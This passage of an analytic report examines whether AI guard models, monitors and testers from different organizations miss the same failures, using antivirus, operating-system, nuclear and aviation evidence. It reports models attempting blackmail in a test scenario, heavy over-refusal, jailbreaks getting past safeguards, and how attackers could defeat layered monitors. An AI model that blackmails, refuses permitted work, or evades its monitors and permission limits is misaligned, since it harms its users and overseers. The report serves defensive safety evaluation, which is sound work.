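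The failures still overlapped heavily. The dataset labels 3,178 of the prompts as malicious. If the models had failed independently on those prompts, at the same individual rates, at least one model would have failed on about 1,250 of them, but the actual number was 509. Much of this overlap could come from differences in difficulty, since many of the prompts labelled malicious may be easy for any model to handle safely. The models were fairly small chat models answering requests, so the failures of commercial guard models could overlap more or less.

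Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a seven-layer safeguard stack. They could not distinguish the failures shared by any two layers from the agreement between two repeated tests with no safeguard.

### What a different company name tells a buyer

Different company names on two safeguards are weak evidence that the safeguards make different errors. They suggest that different teams wrote the policies and trained the models, which may help with weaknesses specific to one developer, like those of the Gemma models. They also make it less likely that one supplier's outage will disable both safeguards, unless one company is reselling the other's service. But they don't justify multiplying the two failure rates as if the errors were independent, and among the leading judges, coming from different companies made no visible difference. A buyer would learn more by asking which base model and training data each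 product uses, if the suppliers are willing to answer.

To find out whether a second safeguard is worth buying, the buyer has to run it and the current one on the same harmful requests and count how many of the current one's misses it stops. Also testing a second model from the current supplier, and something of a different kind such as a small open-weight model or fixed text-matching rules, would show whether the benefit comes from changing suppliers. The buyer should use the same requests for every candidate, so that none gets an easier set, and adjust each one to block the same share of legitimate requests, because a filter that blocks more of everything will also stop more of the current safeguard's misses.

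The test needs enough misses to be informative. If the first safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests, 1,000 such requests will produce about 100 misses. That is enough to estimate the share of those misses that the second safeguard stops, to within about 10 percentage points. If the first safeguard misses 1%, the buyer needs about 10,000 requests for the same precision. Some of the requests should come from people who have not seen either supplier's list of harms. The buyer should also repeat the test after each major update to either model, because the overlap in misses may change.

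## Field comparisons of testers and defenders from different organizations

Researchers can also give several companies or institutes the same thing to examine or defend, then count how many of one organization's misses another catches. The best counts come from computer security, where dozens of companies look for the same malicious files. AI has had only a few such exercises, and most of their published results are descriptions rather than counts.

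### Antivirus products on the same malware

*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) compared 32 antivirus products on 1,599 malicious programs that had attacked decoy computers in 2008. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the comparison with newer products and programs. Both groups submitted each program to VirusTotal every day for up to several weeks. A pair of products catches a program if either one flags it. Both groups left out products that failed more than 10% of the daily tests, because almost any second product looks useful when paired with a very bad one.

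| | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | 1,599 | 922 |
| Products tested | 32 | 42 |
| Products kept for the comparison | 26 | 35 |
| Single products that caught everything | None | None |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | Under 12% |
| Groups of three that caught everything | 52% | Under 24% |
| Most products that missed the same program | 14 | 31 |
| Programs that every product missed | None | None |

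Adding a second product clearly helped in both years, but less in 2012. The eight best products of 2012 each missed only one or two of about 20,000 daily tests. The hardest program got past 31 of the 35 products, so it must have got past at least four of those eight. Several of the best products therefore shared a weakness, since even two of them would very rarely have missed the same test if their misses had been independent.

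The share of pairs that caught everything is a strict measure, because a single miss disqualifies a pair. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) gives detection rates instead, of 95% for McAfee, 90% for Symantec and 88% for Kaspersky. McAfee and Symantec together caught 96% of the malware, so both missed 4%, compared with 0.5% if their misses were independent. Symantec caught only about a fifth of what McAfee missed. Adding Kaspersky, which had the lowest rate of the three, raised the total to 98%, halving the remaining misses. These fractions are rough because the percentages are rounded, but they suggest that a product's own detection rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to other products.

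A detector built for the same study used different evidence, the Windows logs of what programs do. It caught a significant fraction of the malware that combinations of the three products had missed.

Attacks that every defender misses are hard to count, because someone else has to recognize them as attacks. The audit-log study mostly relied on VirusTotal's verdicts to decide what was malware, so a program that no product flagged would not have counted. The decoy computers avoid this problem, since any program that an attack installs on them is malicious, whether or not antivirus products flag it. *AndroTruth* (2025) avoids it by taking labels from experts' technical reports, and its collection includes samples of Gigabud, a family of Android malware, that no antivirus product detected. A company that uses guard models to label its test requests has the same problem, because harmful requests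 that all the guards miss will count as harmless.

The antivirus figures have other limits. Neither of the decoy-computer studies measured false alarms, and both tested only the part of each product that compares files with known malware. VirusTotal also shares samples with the antivirus companies, which may copy each other's verdicts, so the products did not work independently.

Different companies also respond at different speeds. When two products both miss a new program, a customer with both is exposed only until the faster company starts detecting it. Some products also later missed programs they had already detected, as Comodo did with 139 of the 922 programs in 2012, perhaps because the company had deleted a rule to reduce false alarms. A second product can cover such lapses, which a single test before purchase would not reveal.

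### Flaws that operating systems share

Earlier writers on software monoculture assumed that different operating systems have different flaws. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011), in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, checked this for 11 versions of Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD, using a US government database of vulnerabilities reported from 1994 to 2010.

Garcia and colleagues found 1,887 distinct vulnerabilities across 11 systems, and most pairs of systems had relatively few in common. The counts for each system add up to 2,556, which is 669 more than the number of distinct vulnerabilities, because a shared vulnerability is counted once for each system it affects. Each shared vulnerability adds at least one to that excess, so at most 669 were shared. At least 1,218 of the 1,887, or 65%, therefore affected only one system.

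The choice of pair still matters, because the 11 systems include Windows 2000 and Windows 2003, which have much more code in common than either has with Linux. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) added another year of data and concluded that a well-chosen set of systems can avoid most or even all shared vulnerabilities.

They argue for diversity partly because it can give suppliers time to fix flaws. If an attacker has to control several computers that do the same job, and those computers run different systems with no flaws in common, the attacker has to find a new flaw for each. A supplier may fix the first flaw before the attacker finds the last.

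The database lists flaws rather than successful attacks. If a shared flaw needs a different attack on each system, the count of shared flaws overstates the danger. But the count leaves out shared flaws that nobody has reported.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models for the exercise, so the results describe the models and not the finished products. The table combines results from *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI's own report (2025).

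| Type of problem | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with misuse | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than Claude; o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4 | Resistance was slightly below that of o3 and o4-mini, but mostly because of grading errors |
| Refusing too much | o3 did so in about 4% of extreme scenarios | Claude refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy |
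| Flattering users or endorsing delusions | A problem to some degree in every model except o3 | Not among the main tests |
| Scheming | o3 tried blackmail in 9% of runs of one artificial scenario, o4-mini in 1% | Sonnet 4 had one of the lowest rates; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first |
| Disobeying the operator's instructions | Not among the main tests | Claude was about as good as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better |

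OpenAI learned fairly little that was entirely new. It reported that the problems Anthropic found mostly matched its own research priorities. The clearest additions were tests on subjects OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whistleblowing by models and the quasi-spiritual language that models sometimes fall into in very long conversations. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's results helped it learn about its own models' limitations, but did not list flaws it had previously missed. The exercise therefore shows that another developer will run some different tests, but it does not establish how many flaws the first developer had overlooked.

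Both companies had built their tests from experience with their own models. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by probing OpenAI's models. Claude did well, as OpenAI expected, but it could have had weaknesses that those prompts did not reveal. Anthropic had similarly designed its blackmail scenarios around problems it already knew about in Claude.

Unfamiliar models can also make an outside test less accurate. Anthropic's software was built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had one Claude model run the conversations and another grade them. The grader usually did not know which model it was grading, but AI judges tend to favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, so it may have been lenient with Claude. OpenAI found many errors by its own automated grader, especially when a model redirected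 a harmful request instead of bluntly refusing it.

Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because organizing them takes so much work. They think publishing test materials is easier to extend to more developers. Publishing would let more people run the tests, but it has the usual drawback of shared test sets.

OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed testing each other's models again. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that each company would get access to the other's commercial models and agree not to keep the data, but that the deal was not complete.

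### Government institutes and outside assessors

Government testers have found serious flaws that developers had missed. When the US AI Safety Institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October 2024 release, jailbreaks that were already public got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. According to OpenAI, an attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's other protections had seemed to make the flaws harmless, but CAISI found a way past them by combining expertise in ordinary cybersecurity and in AI agents. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological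 misuse.

These cases show that a second organization can find important problems, though developers seldom publicize outside tests that found nothing. The institutes' testers had different employers and skills from the developers' own teams, and they also added more hours of testing. The cases don't show which of these differences helped.

In a February 2025 exercise led by Singapore, institutes from several countries jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The testers used over 6,000 newly translated prompts (Vij et al., 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

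An institute can take part in a joint test without having a say in its design. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined three exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes and recorded separately whether each institute had authority over the design and whether it ran the models itself. The study found no published exercise by the network after July 2025.

More outside testing began in 2026, although Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the work still happens inside tech companies. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organizations access to internal models, data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will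 assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models as they train, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Outside assessors who can read a developer's internal records may find failures that they couldn't see through a public product. But they also work closely with the developer's staff and documents, and may come to see the risks as the developer does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that such assessors give a second opinion on alignment techniques, and notes that some of this work may need expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's. As with Illinois's auditors, few people are likely to qualify.

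The testing company Gray Swan runs the same tests on many developers' models. It pays for its public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. It has developed 12 tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's models were among the worst in its public results, so Gray Swan doesn't seem to have scored its partner leniently.

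### Red teams with different backgrounds

Developers often recruit red-teamers from varied backgrounds, hoping they will think of different harms. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4, and acknowledged in its 2023 system card that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

Testers' language and culture seem to affect which failures they find. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence asked people from nine Asian countries, including specialists in language and culture, to look for cultural stereotypes in four models. Most of the stereotypes they found were in regional languages, not English. An English-speaking team would probably have missed many of these, but the exercise had no comparison team with the same amount of time, so it can't show how many.

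People's backgrounds also affect which answers they consider harmful. In *STAR*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers to red-team attacks aimed at particular demographic groups. Members of the targeted group were more likely than others to say the model had broken a rule. A varied team may therefore report more problems even if everyone sees the same answers.

There is less evidence that assigning similar people different roles has this effect. Björn Regnell, Per Runeson and Thomas Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, had 30 students look for defects in software requirements from the viewpoint of a user, a designer or a tester. The three groups did not differ significantly in which defects they found. Real users and designers might have differed more, because their experience would have differed as well as their instructions.

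### Estimating what two testers missed

Two testers can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many flaws neither has found. Suppose the first tester finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second has found half of the first tester's 40. If it has also found half of all the flaws, its 30 are half the total, which is therefore 60 (40 × 30 / 20). Together they have found 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain.

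Now suppose the testers use many of the same prompts. Each still finds as many flaws as before, but both find 27 of the same ones. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30 / 27, or about 44, although the actual number of flaws hasn't changed.

| | Separate prompts | Shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by both testers | 20 | 27 |
| Different flaws found | 50 | 43 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 44 |
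| Approximate 95% range for the total | 50 to 70 | 43 to 47 |
| Estimated number still to find | 10 | 1 |
| Actual number still to find, if there are 60 | 10 | 17 |

With shared prompts, the estimate is further from the truth but looks more precise. A developer might stop testing because only one flaw seems to be left, when there are 17.

Lionel Briand and colleagues (2000) studied such methods for software inspections in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They found that no method was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the methods could substantially underestimate the number of defects. A developer whose two testers had the same scope should therefore treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

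If the testers divide the subjects between them, they find fewer flaws in common and the estimate is too high. With only 10 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 120. Testers can also have little overlap because they disagree about what counts as a flaw. In *Comparative Usability Evaluation*, Rolf Molich and colleagues (2004) had nine teams look for usability problems on the Hotmail website. The teams reported 310 different problems, 232 of which appeared in only one team's report. Some of these were probably real problems that the other eight teams missed, and others may have been matters of taste.

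To use the method on AI safeguards, testers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as one flaw, because a hundred wordings of the same request could be counted as a hundred flaws or as one. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 reports describe broad types of behaviour and give no matching lists of flaws, so they can't support this kind of estimate.

### Which differences between organizations help

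IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the testers form their own understanding of the problem the system has to solve and did not help develop the system. Managerial independence means a separate organization chooses what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. Financial independence means the developer does not control the testers' budget.

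An outside tester may be independent in only some respects. For example, an AI company can hire a firm that uses its own methods but still decide which models the firm can test and when it has to finish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal relationship between AI companies and their evaluators, with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules.

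The best evidence on funding comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the new payment arrangement may not explain the whole effect. Independent funding can make testers more honest about what they find, but these auditors already knew what to measure, and there is little reason to expect such funding to help testers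 think of new harms.

| Difference | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Employer | Often helps, but the best antivirus products still missed the same program |
| Funding | Makes reporting more honest; no sign that it reveals new types of flaw |
| Control over scope | Probably important, but nobody has tested it separately |
| Profession or language | Helps when people have different knowledge; different instructions may not be enough |
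| Data and methods | Good evidence from the detector that used audit logs |
| Threat model | Strong reasons in theory, with few direct comparisons |

A tester's employer matters mostly because testers at different organizations tend to have different skills, data and threat models. Anthropic's tests added to OpenAI's because Anthropic had thought about whistleblowing, and CAISI had a mix of skills that suited the flaws it found. Testers from a new organization who matched the existing ones in skills, data and threat model would probably add little beyond extra hours of work.

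A tester can also have all the formal signs of independence and still start from the developer's list of harms. Suppose the list omits a subject in which the model has 20 flaws. Two outside firms work through the list, find 40 and 30 flaws with 20 in common, and estimate a total of 60. That estimate may be right for the listed subjects, but the model has 80 flaws. Hiring more firms to work through the same list would not reveal the other 20, nor would paying the firms from a public fund. Technical independence would reveal them if the developer followed the standard's definition and let the firms decide for themselves what could go wrong. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests could find flaws like these if it can look for problems outside OpenAI's existing categories.

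## Nuclear and aviation rules on which differences count

For decades, nuclear regulators and aircraft makers have had to decide how different two protections must be. They can rarely measure how often both fail together, because a reactor's protection system may never face a serious accident. Instead, they assume that a common failure has happened, check what would still work, and compare how the protections were designed and who built them.

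### The US nuclear method

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became more concerned about common-mode failures when plants began replacing analog protection systems with computers. Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, explain that identical mechanical parts tend to fail at different times because they wear differently. Identical programs contain the same bugs and receive nearly the same inputs, so they can all fail at once. During a test at the Turkey Point plant, a bug stopped the controllers for emergency equipment from leaving their self-test mode, and all of them were in that mode when the test required the equipment. Good quality control doesn't prevent such failures and can make them more likely by making every copy the same.

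Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) sets out the method that the NRC still uses. An analyst divides the plant's control and protection systems into blocks, such as single computers, chosen so that a fault inside one block should not spread to others. The analyst then assumes that a block and every block like it fail together and produce the most harmful credible outputs.

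For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the analyst then checks whether the other systems and the human operators could still keep radiation within legal limits. If they couldn't, the owner has to add another protection or justify leaving the gap. The added protection can be simpler than the first, or even an operator with a manual switch if there is enough time to use it. But the owner must document why it is unlikely to fail from the same cause.

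The analyst does not need to identify the specific bug. Preckshot considers it impossible to list every software error in a reasonable time, and unnecessary because many different errors have the same effect. Similarly, an AI developer could ask what would happen if a jailbreak got a request past its filter, without knowing which jailbreak would work.

### Seven types of difference

Preckshot lists six types of difference for judging whether two protections are likely to fail together, and ranks the forms of each type by how much they help. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) splits equipment into two types, making seven in total, and gives each type a weight.

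| Type of difference | Most effective form | Least effective form | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | Different arrangement of components | 1.000 |
| Signal | Different quantities that sensors detect by different physical effects | Same quantity, second set of similar sensors | 0.867 |
| Logic (originally software) | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming language | 0.733 |
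| Life cycle (originally human) | Different companies | Different testers or installers | 0.683 |
| Processing equipment | Different processor architecture | Different internal data connections | 0.644 |
| Function | Different mechanism, such as inserting control rods or adding boron | Different response time | 0.600 |
| Manufacturer | Different makers of fundamentally different equipment | Different versions from one maker | 0.250 |

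A pair of protections earns points for each difference between them, and the suggested pass mark is 271. Having different companies develop the two protections earns 48 points, including automatic credit for different designers and testers. Measuring a different quantity by a different physical effect earns 43, and using a different mechanism earns 30. Using a different technology earns about 170 or more, because the scoring tool automatically adds credit for different companies, designers and processing equipment. Users are supposed to remove that credit if these are not in fact different.

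A different company therefore counts for slightly more than a different signal, but far too little to pass on its own. In one worked example, a reactor protection system with different mechanisms, signals and algorithms scores only 152, and the owner adds an analog backup. All three model strategies in the NRC's 2010 report combine different companies, functions and signals with at least some difference in technology. Britain's Sizewell plant, for example, pairs a computerized protection system with an analog one.

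Preckshot considers human differences the hardest type to assess. A new company may bring a fresh approach but also make basic mistakes that an experienced one would avoid. Using different manufacturers doesn't guarantee different equipment either, since two suppliers may put their own labels on the same circuit board, much as companies resell one moderation service under several brands.

### Where the weights come from

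The weights measure how often engineers used each type of difference, not how well it worked. The NRC's researchers counted the differences in 15 strategies from nuclear plants, other industries and national guidance. These strategies used the four life-cycle differences 41 times out of a possible 60, which gives the weight of 0.683. The researchers assumed that engineers would choose effective differences more often, but engineers might also choose whatever is cheap or easy to explain to a regulator. Before 2010, plant owners often concluded that using different people was the difference regulators were most likely to accept.

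Small counting choices also affect the order. Function has a lower weight than life cycle mainly because only four strategies used different response times, although differences in purpose or control logic were among the most common. Within the life-cycle type, all 15 strategies used different designers, but only seven used different companies. Using different companies still earns the most points because the researchers kept the 1994 ranking, which rests on expert judgement.

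The pass mark has a similar weakness. It is the average score of the 15 strategies, so some of the strategies that supposedly define good practice must fall below it. An average also can't show how much diversity would reduce the chance of a common failure to an acceptable level.

*Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's guidance for staff who review digital systems, says that the scoring method "has not been benchmarked" and shouldn't be the only justification for a design. The list of differences is therefore more useful than the scores for checking what two protections share.

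### The 2024 guidance

Revision 9 of the review guidance, issued in May 2024, keeps the basic method but gives plant owners more ways to satisfy it. They can show that differences within the system prevent the common failure, that another protection would handle it, or that its consequences would be acceptable. Under a 2023 policy change, they can also argue that the failure adds little risk. They must provide a separate, different protection only when the risk is significant and no other measure is adequate.

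An owner who relies on differences within one system has to show that each part can perform the safety function alone. The parts can't share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure would stop them all, or a maintenance tool that could damage them all. The Space Shuttle's backup computer, for example, ran different software on a different machine but used the same clock as the four main computers. When a clock problem made the main computers appear to fail on the launch pad, the crew had to abandon the launch.

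Testing can replace diversity only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is feasible for very simple devices but not for language models.

The guidance may change again. According to Mirion (2026), a supplier to the nuclear industry, the NRC is revising its regulations wholesale under a presidential order. Common-cause failure also remains hard to measure. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) still lists it among the main challenges in assessing digital systems.

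### Boeing and Airbus

Boeing and Airbus made different choices about the computers that control their aircraft. The Boeing 777, certified in 1995, has three identical flight computers. Each contains three processors of different makes, but all run software from the same source code. Boeing had originally planned for separate teams to write different programs.

According to the NRC's 2010 report, Boeing said it abandoned that plan because managing several teams would be difficult and prone to error, and isolating them would impair communication about the requirements. Boeing also doubted that separate programs would avoid common programming errors. It still used a different compiler for each type of processor (a compiler translates source code into instructions the processor can run). This exposed ten compiler errors, none of them common to two compilers.

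Airbus chose to vary the software in its flight computers. The A320, certified in 1988, has primary and secondary computers from different suppliers, with different processors and different rules for controlling the aircraft. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them. Separate teams programmed the two channels in different languages, so the aircraft has four different control programs. For the later A340, one company supplied both types of computer but kept the development teams separate.

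Boeing's argument is strongest when several teams write programs for the same requirements and inherit the same mistakes from them. But Airbus gave its primary and secondary computers different functions, so a mistake in the requirements for one need not affect the other. Similarly, under an older edition of ARP 4754, an aviation industry standard, engineers can claim credit only for the kinds of error that a difference covers, and different functions can cover errors in both requirements and programming.

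Regulators certified both companies' aircraft, so approval alone doesn't show which approach is safer.

### An imagined AI stack

The nuclear list can also help identify AI safeguards that differ only in name. The following example is hypothetical.

Suppose an AI agent manages customers' cloud servers and has four safeguards. Its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, a guard model checks each request and answer, a monitor reviews each account's activity over several weeks, and ordinary access controls stop the agent from deleting backups. The guard and the monitor run on the same base model as the agent, and one team wrote the threat model for all four.

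| Safeguard | Real differences from the trained refusal | Differences only in name |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Its task is to classify text, so instructions aimed at the agent may not affect it | Separate product and staff, but the same base model, list of harms and text |
| Account monitor | It has a different signal, several weeks of activity, and a different response time | Separate program, but the same base model interprets the records using the same list |
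| Limit on permissions | Ordinary code blocks deletion without having to recognize a harmful request | None, unless the agent can change its own permissions or the guard approves exceptions |

Suppose the base model can't recognize a certain disguise for harmful requests. Because three of the safeguards use that model, a cautious analyst would assume all three fail. The limit on permissions would still protect the backups, but no safeguard would remain against a user who only wanted instructions for attacking someone else's servers. The developer could move the monitor to another base model or add simple rules that detect unusual patterns in account records.

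A gap in the threat model could defeat all four safeguards. Suppose the team considered that the agent might delete backups, but not that it might overwrite them with useless data. The refusal, guard and monitor might all allow the overwriting, and so would the access controls. Buying the guard from another company would help only if that company had thought of overwriting. A limit that stopped the agent from changing backups at all would work even if nobody had thought of overwriting.

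The safeguards could also share a dependency that has nothing to do with AI. If one administrator's password can both change the agent's permissions and switch off the monitor, anyone who steals it can defeat two safeguards that otherwise have little in common.

### Attackers and frequent updates

The nuclear method transfers poorly to deliberate attacks. NRC's 2024 guidance on common failures covers only hidden design defects, which events in the plant may trigger by chance. The analyst assumes that only one set of similar blocks fails at a time and that the others respond correctly to whatever signals they receive. But an attacker can use one trick against the guard model and another against the monitor, even if the two safeguards have nothing in common. A developer would therefore also need to consider combinations of separate failures and let testers adapt their attacks to each safeguard.

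Nuclear regulators also treat common-cause software failures as rare enough to analyse with realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones. AI developers have less reason to treat such failures as rare. In Yang's test of safeguard layers for AI agents, two AI judges both missed about 5% of the actions they should have blocked.

The method also depends on a fairly stable design and a known list of accidents. A reactor's physics limits what can go wrong, and its owner often needs the regulator's approval before changing a protection system. An AI agent's possible harms change whenever it gains a new tool, and suppliers can replace the model behind a safeguard without changing the product's name. If a guard's supplier switched to the same base model as the agent, two different safeguards could become much more alike. A developer would need suppliers to disclose when they change a base model.
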